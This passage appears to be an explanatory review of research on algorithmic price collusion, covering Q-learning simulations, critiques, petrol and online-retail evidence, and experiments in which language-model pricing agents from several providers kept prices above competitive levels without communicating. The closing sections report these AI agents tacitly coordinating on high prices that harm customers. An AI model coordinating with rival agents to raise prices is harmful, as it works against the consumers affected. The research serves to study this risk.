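Together, these results are good evidence that the programs learned tacit collusion in this market. They do not explain why two programs that start with random choices settle on high prices instead of competitive ones, and the researchers say the learning process needs to be better understood.

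### More firms, unequal costs and uncertain demand

Real markets have more than two firms, and the firms are rarely identical. The researchers changed one feature of the market at a time and kept the learning settings the same.

| Market | Δ |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| One firm's cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| One firm's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
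| Demand varies at random, smaller swings | 0.80 |
| Demand varies at random, larger swings | 0.70 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
| 100 prices to choose from instead of 15 | 0.70 |

More competitors made collusion harder, as theory predicts, though the direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. Even with four firms, the Δ of 0.56 would correspond to a common price of about 1.63, compared with a competitive price of 1.33. Part of the decline in Δ may come from poorer learning, because the table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to over 750,000 with four. With more time to explore and a lower learning rate, Δ for three firms rose from 0.64 to almost 0.75. In the earlier working paper, where products were less alike and the learning settings were different, Δ was 0.74 with three firms and 0.70 with four.

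Unequal costs were expected to make coordination harder, because the firms have to settle on two different prices and on how to share the profit. The programs still coordinated, but they earned less in total than they could have. Maximizing total profit would require the low-cost firm to sell more and the high-cost firm to sell less, with no way to compensate the high-cost firm for its loss. The programs settled on prices that favoured the high-cost firm. When one firm's cost was half the other's, the high-cost firm's profit relative to its competitive level was 27% higher than the low-cost firm's.

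To make demand uncertain, the researchers varied the appeal of buying nothing. In each round it took one of three values with equal probability, and the programs had to set their prices before they could know which. In the version with larger swings, the weight on buying nothing could rise from its normal 1 to 2.7 or fall to 0.37. Collusion weakened but did not disappear.

Random entry and exit weakened coordination on high prices the most. With it, the programs played best responses to each other in fewer than 10% of sessions and punished price cuts only mildly, and in a sizable share of cases a firm could profit from cutting its price.

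All of these changes affect the whole market or stay fixed once the session begins. Calvano and colleagues did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs that its rival cannot see, which they say might make collusion harder to sustain. If a supplier raises a firm's costs for a few months and then lowers them again, the firm has an innocent reason to cut its price, but the cut looks like cheating to its rival. The rival's program would start needless price wars if it punished every cut, but it could be exploited if it let them all pass.

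### Firms that take turns

In the 2020 simulation, both firms change their prices at the same time. Klein considers this unlikely for real pricing programs and instead has two Q-learning programs take turns. One changes its price while the other's stays fixed, and they swap in the next period.

Klein's market is also simpler. The products are identical, so the firm with the lower price gets all the customers, and firms with equal prices share them. Production costs nothing. Total sales are 1 − p, where p is the lower price. The firms' combined profit is highest when both charge 0.50, which earns each firm 0.125 a period.

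A program sees only its rival's current price, which makes the table much smaller. With seven possible prices, from 0 to 1, it has 49 entries instead of 3,375. Because each price lasts for two periods, the program has to count the profit from both before it can choose again. The new information in each update is therefore

π + δ × π′ + δ² × max Q(s′, p′),

where π is the profit in the period when the program sets its price, π′ is the profit in the next period, after the rival has responded, and s′ is the rival's new price.

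Suppose both firms charge 0.50 and one cuts to 0.33. It takes the whole market and earns 0.222 instead of 0.125. The rival then cuts to 0.17, and the first firm earns nothing. If the first firm goes back to 0.50, it earns nothing for another period, until the rival also raises its price to 0.50. The first firm makes 0.222 over the three periods, but would have made 0.375 by staying at 0.50. The threat of this retaliation can hold the price at 0.50 even though neither program keeps a record of its own past prices.

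Klein counts profits as supracompetitive only if they exceed those of the most competitive Edgeworth cycle, which is a stricter test than comparing them with the zero profit of a price equal to cost. In an Edgeworth cycle, firms undercut each other step by step until one gives up and jumps back to a high price. Such cycles can arise without collusion when firms take turns setting prices, because charging a price close to cost forever is not the best they can do. With seven possible prices, Klein's most competitive cycle runs 0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0 and then repeats. Joint profit in those five periods is 0, 0.250, 0.222, 0.139 and 0, so each firm earns an average of 0.061 per period, about half the collusive profit.

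With only a few prices to choose from, the programs often settled on a collusive equilibrium, in which profits were above the benchmark and neither program could earn more by changing its strategy. Klein also forced one program to deviate and found that the other's response worked as a punishment, as in the 2020 simulation. Collusion therefore does not depend on firms changing their prices at the same time.

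When the programs had more prices to choose from, they more often ended up in price cycles rather than at a fixed price. Average prices were still above the competitive benchmark, but the cycles were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one program could have earned more by behaving differently. The cycles are weaker evidence of collusion than the fixed prices, even though customers overpay in both cases. Similar cycles are common in petrol markets, where economists have often suspected tacit collusion.

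### What the programs have in common

The programs in the 2020 simulation exchange no messages and pool no data, and each one's only instruction is to maximise its own profit.

The two algorithms are still more alike than most competitors' software would be. Both use Q-learning with the same α and β, start from the same table of estimates, choose from the same 15 prices, and look back one round.

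However, programs that learn by the same method can still develop different pricing rules. The prices they settle on and their responses to a price cut vary from session to session, depending on what each pair happened to try. Calvano and colleagues demonstrated this by matching each trained program with a new partner that had trained with a different program. With random exploration switched off, Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. The programs then adapted to each other and settled in less than a tenth of the original time, at a profit somewhat below the old level. A firm could therefore train its program in a simulation before using it, but the program would still have to learn to coordinate with its actual rival.

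The earlier working paper tests some cases in which the two firms' programs differ. In its standard case, α is 0.05 for both firms and Δ is 0.80. Halving one firm's α lowered Δ to 0.75, and doubling it left Δ at 0.80. Halving one firm's β made almost no difference, and doubling it lowered Δ to 0.78. In each case, the firm that put less weight on new experience, or explored less, earned slightly more than its rival.

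In another test, two programs finished learning and stopped experimenting before a third firm entered with an untrained program. Δ was 0.74, the same as when three firms learned together from the beginning, and the newcomer earned about as much as the others.

These differences are small compared with those between real companies' software. Every program in the tests is a Q-learner with the same memory and list of prices, and the researchers call the results "highly preliminary". In the published article, they say coordination may be easier between programs of the same class, and leave markets with different kinds of learning algorithm to future research.

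## Is this collusion or incomplete learning, and does it happen in real markets?

The Q-learning programs in the 2020 simulation charged high prices and cut them when a rival cut its own. Critics mostly accept those results but doubt that they apply to real competitors. They argue that such programs may charge high prices because they have learned badly, and that two companies would probably not choose such similar programs without agreeing to.

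### High prices without memory

Learning programs can reach high prices even if they have no way to punish a price cut. Suppose the two firms from the last section can charge only the competitive price of 1.47 or the monopoly price of 1.92. Their programs are stateless, meaning they keep no record of past prices. Each program has one estimate for each price and usually charges the price with the higher estimate.

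| Profit in one round | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Firm charges 1.92 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does, so a firm that knew these figures and cared only about the current round would always charge it. The programs have only estimates from past rounds, which in this example ignore future profits. Suppose both have been charging the low price, 1.47, for some time, and each still estimates that the high price earns 0.25, based on the last time it charged that price. Each now earns 0.22 a round, so its estimate for the low price drifts down toward 0.22. Once that estimate falls below 0.25, the program switches to the high price.

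If only one program switches to the high price, it earns 0.12 and soon goes back to the low price. If both switch in the same round, each earns 0.34 and they stay at the high price until one eventually tries the low price at random and earns 0.37. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes how stateless programs alternate between high and low prices in this way. Economists call this spurious collusion because neither program can punish the other.

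The programs return to high prices because their estimates for unused prices are out of date, and because they switch together. More random experimenting would keep the estimates current. While the rival charges 1.47, each trial of the high price earns only 0.12, which soon lowers the outdated estimate of 0.25 to below 0.22. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites simulations in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough showed no collusion.

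Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that operate batteries, buying electricity to store and sell later. The programs receive only past market prices and their own profits as information, and they quickly learned to behave as if they were colluding. Abada and Lambin also attribute this to too little experimenting, which they show could produce the result without any sophisticated strategy.

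However, too much experimenting also raises prices. If two programs chose at random from the 15 prices in the 2020 simulation, their average price would be 1.70 and their collusion index Δ would be about 0.5. Conjeaud and colleagues found that Δ first fell and then rose as they increased the exploration rate. A moderately high Δ can therefore come from random pricing.

### Does the objection apply to programs with memory?

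The programs in the 2020 simulation remembered the last round's prices, and Δ fell sharply when the researchers removed that memory, so spurious collusion cannot explain most of their extra profit. But Epivent and Lambin found in a 2024 paper, cited by Conjeaud and colleagues, that programs with memory respond to a rival's price rise in the same way as to a price cut, even when they have settled on prices below the competitive level. This casts some doubt on whether the price cuts in the simulation were punishments, because a firm trying to keep prices high has no reason to punish a rival for raising them.

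This makes the response harder to interpret as a deliberate defence of high prices, but it doesn't change the finding that a price cut usually lost money.

Better software could still take advantage of such programs while they are learning. *Collusion by mistake* (Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, 2024) finds that some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the ones that seemed to collude, and concludes that technical progress may sometimes reduce the problem.

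Mathematical results give some support to the opposite view, that competent learning can lead to collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a proof by Possnig for firms that choose how much to produce. If the firms' algorithms use more information than the last period's price, the algorithms have a positive probability of settling on a collusive equilibrium. That probability may be small, so the proof does not show that collusion is common.

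*Learning to Charge More* describes another proof, which shows that Q-learning can learn a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift under certain conditions, including high initial estimates. A player using this strategy repeats a choice that went well and changes one that went badly. In the two-price example, if one firm undercuts the other, both charge 1.47 in the next round and then return to 1.92. The firm that undercuts earns about 0.59 over the first two rounds, but would have earned 0.67 by keeping its price high. In the proof, both players use a single table of estimates, which is closer to one vendor training a program for two clients than to two companies building their own.

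### Learning from prices a firm did not charge

Ordinary Q-learning updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes designed programs that also calculate what every other price would have earned. Frick (2026) writes in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that this speeds up learning considerably and typically brings prices down to the competitive level.

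In the two-price example, while both firms charge 1.47, each program can calculate that 1.92 would have earned it 0.12. Its earlier estimate of 0.25 for the high price soon falls, so it has no reason to return to that price. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that collusive behaviour also disappeared in auctions once bidding programs could see the previous highest bid and work out what other bids would have earned.

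A firm needs a good model of demand to make this calculation. A shop that sold 40 units at $20 knows its revenue, but it can only estimate how many it would have sold at $18. A poor model gives poor estimates for all the prices the shop did not charge.

The calculation can also leave out the rival's response. If both firms charge 1.92, it shows that a firm charging 1.47 would have earned 0.37 instead of 0.34, but not that the rival might cut its own price in the next round. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* notes that Asker and his co-authors' evidence comes from stateless programs, which cannot retaliate. Their evidence is therefore strong on spurious collusion but much weaker on high prices that depend on a threat of retaliation.

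### Programs that change prices at different times

In most simulations, firms change their prices at the same moment or take strict turns. Conjeaud and colleagues instead let each program change its price at random times. They varied q, the probability that when one program changed its price, the other did too. At q = 1 the programs always moved together, and at q = 0 they moved independently.

Collusion between stateless programs weakened as q fell, and the outcome was close to competitive at q = 0. A program that raises its price alone earns little until its rival next changes price, and by then its estimate for the high price may already have fallen. In one test, two programs moved together for 100,000 updates. When their timing was then made independent, they stopped coordinating on the high price.

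For programs with memory, the result depended on what they could observe. Some saw only the rival's average price since their own last update, which can hide a price cut. If the rival charges 1.78 for the first 90% of the interval and 1.50 for the last 10%, the average is 1.75, which looks like a very small cut. Programs that saw only this average and moved independently rarely learned to punish price cuts.

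When the programs could see the rival's current price, Δ stayed very high even at q = 0, and they still responded to a price cut before returning to high prices. Irregular timing therefore works well against spurious collusion but protects much less where competitors can check each other's prices online. The results for programs with memory come from only ten simulations at each value of q, so the contrast between the two kinds of information is more reliable than the exact numbers.

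### Programs that ignore their rivals

A firm might not track its rivals' prices at all. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers who estimate demand from their own prices and sales. In one of their simulated markets, a seller's average demand is

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price,

and production costs nothing. The competitive price is 1.56 and the monopoly price is 2.08.

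Suppose both sellers raise their prices from 1.50 to 1.60 at the same time. Each sees its demand fall from 1.60 to 1.54. If the rival had stayed at 1.50, demand would have fallen to 1.50. A seller who ignores the rival therefore concludes that customers are less sensitive to price than they really are. If the two prices always move together, each seller estimates its demand as 2.5 − 0.6 × own price, and the best price under that estimate is 2.08, the monopoly price. The sellers reach it without punishing each other or even looking at each other's prices.

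Incomplete learning can keep prices above the competitive level, but this depends on the sellers' prices moving together. When Wu and Zeevi gave both sellers the same schedule for experimenting, most simulations settled above the competitive price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. The seller who experimented more learned to price well, while the other usually kept making costly mistakes. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than its rival, and if both keep experimenting at a steady rate, prices become competitive.

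Sellers who included rivals' prices in their estimates earned more than those who did not. In the model, each seller earns the most by including rivals' prices, whatever the others do, and prices then become competitive. Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals is an unreliable way to keep prices high.

Their conclusion does not extend to collusion through threats. The better-informed sellers predict rivals' prices from past averages and choose the price that earns the most in the next round. They never consider how a price cut today might affect a rival's price tomorrow, so tacit collusion cannot arise in the model.

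### A new opponent

A company that trains a pricing program in a simulation usually cannot train it against its competitor's actual program. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn tested programs that had learned to collude by pairing them with opponents they had not trained with. According to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025), competitive pricing replaced the high prices.

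Calvano and colleagues found the same initial breakdown, but high prices mostly returned once their programs resumed learning. A company would have to accept lower profits until then without replacing the program.

### Does learning take too long?

The programs in the 2020 simulation needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which *Artificial Collusion* describes as too slow to matter to a firm. Hettich (2021) calculated in *Algorithmic Collusion* that this would take more than three years even at 30 price changes an hour, then the fastest rate Amazon's automated pricing system allowed.

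Frick tested soft actor-critic, a faster method that uses one neural network to estimate how profitable each price would be and another to choose prices. Q-learning treats 1.62 and 1.60 as unrelated options, but a neural network can use what it learns about one price to improve its estimates for nearby prices. The method also learns to experiment less when one price is clearly better. In Frick's simulations, some pairs of programs learned within 50,000 rounds to sustain high prices through punishment.

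| | Rounds | At one price change an hour | At 30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, two firms | 850,000 | 97 years | 3.2 years |
| Soft actor-critic, two firms | 50,000 | 5.7 years | 69 days |
| Soft actor-critic, four firms | About 100,000 | 11 years | 139 days |

The last column is too optimistic for most products, because each round must last long enough for customers to respond to the new price. A shop that sells three units a day learns almost nothing from two minutes of sales.

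The faster programs also earned lower profits. Frick reports an average Δ of about 0.30 across 100 pairs, compared with 0.85 in the 2020 simulation and the 0.5 that random prices would produce. The profits alone are therefore weak evidence of collusion, and the case for collusion depends on how the programs responded to a price cut.

Frick forced one program at a time to make the price change that would earn it the most in a single round. In 36% of these tests, the change did not increase the program's profit once the rival had responded. This result does not necessarily indicate collusion, since the figure was 41% after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive. A firm that is already charging nearly the best price has little to gain from changing it.

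The price paths are more convincing. When the change was unprofitable, the rival cut its price for a round, and both prices then climbed gradually back to their old level. When the change was profitable, it typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent.

Frick also tried a method called proximal policy optimisation, which raised Δ above 0.80 in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months at one price change an hour. But those programs charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so a competitor could have undercut them without being punished. Such prices hurt customers while they last, but they also give competitors a strong incentive to charge less.

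Frick's results only partly answer the objection about speed. They show that the 850,000 rounds come from using Q-learning and that other methods can learn to punish price cuts much sooner. But six years is still a long time for a method that succeeds in only a minority of tests, and Frick kept the market as simple as in the 2020 simulation, with identical firms and constant costs.

### Would competitors choose programs that collude?

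Simulations usually give both firms the same algorithm with the same settings and start them at the same time, but real firms would have to choose all of this themselves. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel point out that a firm could earn more by switching from Q-learning to the first alternative pricing rule they considered. If each firm would rather use something else, they argue, the two may need a cartel agreement to stay on the same algorithm.

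Carissimo and colleagues model this choice as a game between two algorithm designers. Each designer controls a Q-learning program and chooses its learning rate, its exploration rate and the weight it gives to future profits. Each setting has ten possible values, so each designer has 1,000 options and the two designers have a million combinations. The programs then compete for 40,000 rounds in a market where the cheaper firm gets all the customers, and each designer wants the highest average profit over the whole period.

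This game has only one pair of choices where neither designer would want to change their own choice. In that pair, both programs choose a random price about 28% of the time and use a discount factor of just 0.22. Their prices fluctuate and average slightly above the competitive level.

That discount factor is too low to support the monopoly price through threats. Prices can run from 0 to 6. If both firms charge the monopoly price of 3, each earns 4.5 a round, but a firm that undercuts to 2 earns 8. Even if its rival then charged zero forever, the condition δ ≥ (D − M)/(D − N) from the first section would require a discount factor of at least 0.44. Designers who care about average profit over 40,000 rounds therefore choose programs that give little weight to the future.

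Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their algorithms' settings, a practice they call "algorithm orchestration". The coordinated settings can differ. The pairs that did best for both designers combined a program that experimented often and learned fast with a more cautious one that learned slowly.

The argument has two weak points. First, the designers can choose only a fixed exploration rate, whereas the programs in the 2020 simulation gradually stopped experimenting, so the game does not directly test whether a designer would choose that approach. Second, the designers count every loss during learning, which makes experimenting expensive, but a company that can train its program in a simulation avoids some of those losses. Frick adds that, according to den Boer and his co-authors' own analysis, using learning algorithms can be a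 stable choice if firms are patient or the algorithms learn fast enough.

Even if collusion requires matching settings, competitors could match without an agreement. Two companies might use the same free software and keep its default settings, and a court would have difficulty calling that a meeting of minds.

A shared vendor could match competitors' algorithms and settings more reliably than separate developers could. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) found that it was hard for all the firms to earn supracompetitive profits unless their programs started from the same initial state. It suggests that competitors could restore collusion by agreeing on settings or by using the same pretrained algorithm from a third party. Several of the objections to collusion between separately built algorithms are much weaker when one company supplies the software, because that company can choose the algorithm,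 its settings and its starting point, train the programs against each other, and update their prices at the same time.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations show what algorithms can do, but Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied these stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024).

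They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to nearby competitors. A station that showed several such changes at about the same time had probably begun using software. This method can misclassify a station whose pricing changed for another reason, such as a new manager.

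Average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one did, according to Frick's summary of the study. The margin is only a small part of the price of petrol. If a station earns 9 cents on a litre that costs €1.40, a rise of almost a third in its margin adds nearly 3 cents, or about 2%, to the price.

The difference between one station adopting the software and two adopting it is the most informative result, because it suggests that the software changed how the stations competed with each other. If the software only helped a station respond to demand or control its costs, a station that adopted alone should also have benefited.

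The evidence on these stations does not show whether they shared a vendor. A sudden change in pricing can reveal when a station started using software, but not which company supplied it. Two neighbouring stations could have bought the same product, especially in a market where such software had only recently become widely available. The higher margins could have come from two programs that separately learned to avoid undercutting, or from one vendor's product that set both stations' prices to increase their joint profit.

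Harrington's test, which looks for adopters' prices rising as adoption spreads, does not resolve this. Prices at the German stations fit that pattern, but separately built programs would also produce it if they could sustain high prices only when the rival also had a program that responds quickly. To distinguish the effect of a shared supplier from that of separate programs, researchers would need to know each station's supplier and compare neighbours that shared one with neighbours that did not.

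The timing does not settle the question either. Margins rose gradually over a couple of years, which Frick sees as a sign that the algorithms were learning. But stations changed their prices about once an hour on average, or roughly 17,500 times in two years. That is about a third of the rounds Frick's programs needed and a fiftieth of what Q-learning needed. If the stations' software learned to collude from experience, it learned much faster than the programs in these simulations or had already learned from earlier data. Byrne and de Roos found in an earlier study of petrol prices that people can also learn to coordinate over a similar period.

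Petrol markets have some of the features that make coordination easier in simulations. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, most academic studies find that this raised prices and encouraged tacit collusion. Germany also publishes petrol prices for consumers but lets stations change them at different times. The researchers cite evidence that this policy increased competition. The comparison fits their simulations, although the two countries' markets differ in many other ways.

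### Online shops

Online sellers can see each other's prices and change their own within minutes. Brown and MacKay studied the prices of allergy medicines at five large US online retailers and found that some changed prices much more often than others. The faster retailers tended to charge less. Carissimo and colleagues cite Brown and MacKay's conclusion that such differences in pricing technology can raise prices.

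Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing, and each sells

150 − own price + half of the rival's price

units a day. If they set their prices at the same time, both charge $100. Now suppose one shop can change its price only once a week, while the other can respond within the hour. The slow shop knows that if it raises its price, the fast shop will find it profitable to raise its own too. The slow shop therefore charges about $107 and the fast one about $102.

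| | Price | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop, prices set at the same time | $100 | $10,000 |
| Slow shop | $107 | $10,045 |
| Fast shop | $102 | $10,360 |

Both shops earn more and customers pay more, but neither shop punishes the other or gives up profit to keep prices high. The fast shop charges the price that earns it the most given the slow shop's price. Neither shop needs a learning algorithm, since a one-line rule would be enough. Prices remain far below the $150 that would maximise the shops' combined profit, but they are above the competitive price, and both shops have a reason to keep the arrangement.

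*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) separates collusion, in which several firms' behaviour jointly keeps prices high, from the broader category of anti-competitive algorithmic pricing. The two shops belong in the broader category. Their prices would be hard to challenge under section 1 of the Sherman Act, because each shop acts in its own interest and they have no agreement.

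Musolff's study of sellers on Amazon's marketplace found behavior closer to tacit collusion. Some sellers used programs that undercut competitors for a while and then jumped back to a high price, which could lead the competitors' programs to raise their prices too. The pattern resembles the price cycles in Klein's simulation, but here a seller can choose the jump as a rule rather than have a program discover it by trial and error. The study therefore shows that simple automated rules can help raise prices, but it provides little evidence on whether algorithms learn to collude on their own.

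Online sellers may also share a vendor, since many buy their repricing software from specialist companies. These vendors do not necessarily encourage high prices. Conjeaud and colleagues quote one, Repricer, which advises clients to make their most aggressive moves outside business hours, when most competitors are not adjusting prices.

Wu and Zeevi name only the German petrol study and Musolff's work as empirical evidence of algorithmic collusion, and call such evidence sparse.

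## Do agents from one AI provider collude more than agents from several?

Firms that price with a language model can skip the long training that Q-learning needs, because the developer has already trained the model. They may also use the same model as their competitors without any agreement, because they rent it from the same company. Experiments so far do not show that agents sharing a model generally coordinate more easily, though they might, since each would react much as its rivals do. Prices depend more on which models are in the market, what information they receive and what goals their owners give them.

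### Two copies of GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the two-firm market of the 2020 simulation, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. In every round, the researchers prompt each copy to maximise its user's long-run profit and give it the cost of a unit, a price ceiling, and a record of the last 100 rounds with both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. The model has no memory between rounds, so the researchers have it write down its plans and insights, which they include in its next prompt.

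The prompt does not include the demand formula, suggest retaliating against low prices, or mention that the competitor is also a computer program. The copies cannot send each other messages.

The researchers ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times. The "profit" version told the agent to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The "undercutting" version encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices and added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting version, prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the profit version, they were clearly higher, sometimes above 1.92, and the firms earned close to the monopoly profit.

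A shopkeeper could write either version without thinking about collusion. Asking the model about the risk would not help much. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no.

Each run lasted 300 rounds. At one price change an hour, that is less than two weeks, compared with 97 years for the Q-learning programs. The objection that algorithms learn too slowly to matter is therefore weak when applied to language models.

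In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a newer model that reasons at length before it answers. With the profit version, the average price was 1.79, and the average profit corresponded to a collusion index Δ of about 0.43. If both firms had charged 1.79 in every run, Δ would have been about 0.89, so prices must have varied a lot between firms or between runs.

### Do the agents fear a price war?

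The GPT-4 agents wrote 88,419 sentences of plans, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these were about avoiding one, and about 60% came from agents with the profit version. To test whether such text affects prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model choose its price again. This raised prices by an average of 0.039, while a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038.

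The plans therefore influence prices, which could not be concluded from reading them alone. But the effect of 0.039 is small compared with the 0.22 gap between the competitive price and the average price with the undercutting version, so worry about price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

Fish and colleagues also measured how closely each agent's price followed its rival's. With the profit version, an agent lowered its price by about 0.01 in the round after its rival cut its price by 0.10, and the effect faded over several rounds. With the undercutting version, the response was about a fifth as large. They consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

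Such a mild response would not deter cheating by itself. If both firms charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.60 for a single round, it earns an extra 0.037 in that round and then loses only about 0.021 from its rival's estimated response. The estimate comes from ordinary price changes and may understate the reaction to a sudden deep cut. Still, the evidence of punishment is weaker than for the Q-learning programs, where most forced price cuts lost money.

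### Four providers in one market

In September 2026, Lee tested whether sharing a model affects how much agents collude, which an experiment with two copies of one model cannot show. The test used the four-firm market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The agents ran on the cheapest model from each of four providers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee set each model to do as little reasoning as its provider allows.

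The prompt is a shortened form of the profit version, with a record of 20 rounds instead of 100. An agent can also pass itself a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. Lee ran 11 kinds of market 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. Four kinds used a single model, six had two firms on one model and two on another, and one used all four models. The results below cover the last 50 rounds of each run, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of them.

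| Market | Δ | Average Δ of the same models' single-model markets | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
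| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

Using the same model for every agent is not enough to produce collusion, because results varied widely between models. Four copies of Claude usually converged on one price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 15 rounds and stayed there. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, while the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2.

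#### GPT's negative score

GPT's average price of 2.62 is far above the monopoly price, so its Δ of −0.15 does not indicate fierce competition. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, where so many buyers leave the market that the firms earn less than they would by competing. In two other runs, prices fell below cost. On average, buyers were slightly worse off than they would have been under a monopolist.

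The GPT agents' plans contained only rules for staying near their rivals' prices, with no profit calculations, so market prices followed whichever firm had moved last.

#### Why every Gemini agent opened at 3.00

Gemini agents charged exactly 3.00 in the first round all 220 times they started a run, and Claude agents always started at 2.50. An agent has no history to learn from in that round, and its prompt gives every copy the same information: the number of firms, the cost of 1.00 and the permitted range of 0 to 5. Copies of the same model chose the same price even though the models' output includes some randomness.

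Lee does not explain why Gemini's answer is 3.00, which is halfway between the cost and the maximum price. Claude's answer of 2.50 is halfway between the minimum and maximum prices, so the models may be picking a midpoint. Changing the maximum price would test this.

Sharing a model therefore led four copies of Gemini to start at a common high price without any communication. In 16 runs, they then lowered their prices and earned close to the monopoly profit. In the other four runs, they stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing this in their plans as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

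#### Is it tacit collusion?

Lee calls these outcomes collusion, but it is doubtful that the threat of punishment kept prices high. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents responded to about half of new undercuts by lowering their own price in the next round. Later, Gemini agents did so only 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. A firm that undercut them after the market had settled would often have gone unpunished. The high prices may have lasted mainly because the agents stopped experimenting, which would make the agents easier for a more aggressive competitor to exploit.

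### Does mixing models lower prices?

If a shared model made collusion easier, mixed markets should have a lower Δ than single-model markets of the same models. Across all of Lee's markets, Δ averages 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of that gap comes from GPT. Among markets without a GPT agent, the three mixed markets average 0.66 and the three single-model markets average 0.58. The mixed markets settled in 50 of 60 runs and the single-model markets in 52 of 60. So without GPT, agents from different providers raised their joint profits at least as much as agents from one provider. Their average price was slightly lower, at 1.82 compared with 1.90, partly because four of the Gemini-only runs raised the single-model average by staying at the unprofitably high price of 3.00.

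Lee attributes the results to each model's opening price and when it stops changing its price. Gemini opens highest and mostly stops changing its price after about 30 rounds, so a market with two Gemini firms tends to settle at a high price, and Claude or DeepSeek settles there too. Without Gemini, DeepSeek's early undercutting pulls Claude's price down before Claude stops responding. GPT never stops adjusting its price, so its partners keep adjusting theirs. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT agents settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without them.

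The market with all four models is the best evidence that variety helps customers. Its average price was 1.41, and half of its runs ended near the competitive level. But Lee did not test a market with only Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, so the low price could come from the variety of models or from the erratic GPT agent.

#### How firm are these differences?

Lee made seven comparisons between mixed and single-model markets. If mixing had no effect, seven independent tests at the usual 5% level would still have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive. Lee therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. None of the seven differences was statistically significant on the main test after this correction.

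The drop in the four-model market narrowly passed a second test, with a corrected p-value of 0.049. The rise in Δ in the Gemini and Claude market would also pass that test, since its uncorrected p-value is even smaller. So the evidence that mixing can raise the firms' profits is about as good as the evidence that it can lower them. But the average price in the Gemini and Claude market was 2.08, slightly below the 2.10 average for the two single-model markets. The Gemini and GPT result is too unstable to interpret, because mixing seemed to lower Δ by 0.30 in the first day's runs and raise it by 0.43 in the second day's.

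The experiment also used one prompt, one market and small models with minimal reasoning. Its finding about GPT applies to GPT-5 nano, not to OpenAI's models in general, because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 both earned well above the competitive profit in the two-firm experiments. Models from one provider can evidently differ as much as models from different providers.

### The agent that keeps prices high earns less

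In Lee's two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices but got the smallest share of the benefit among the three models that settled.

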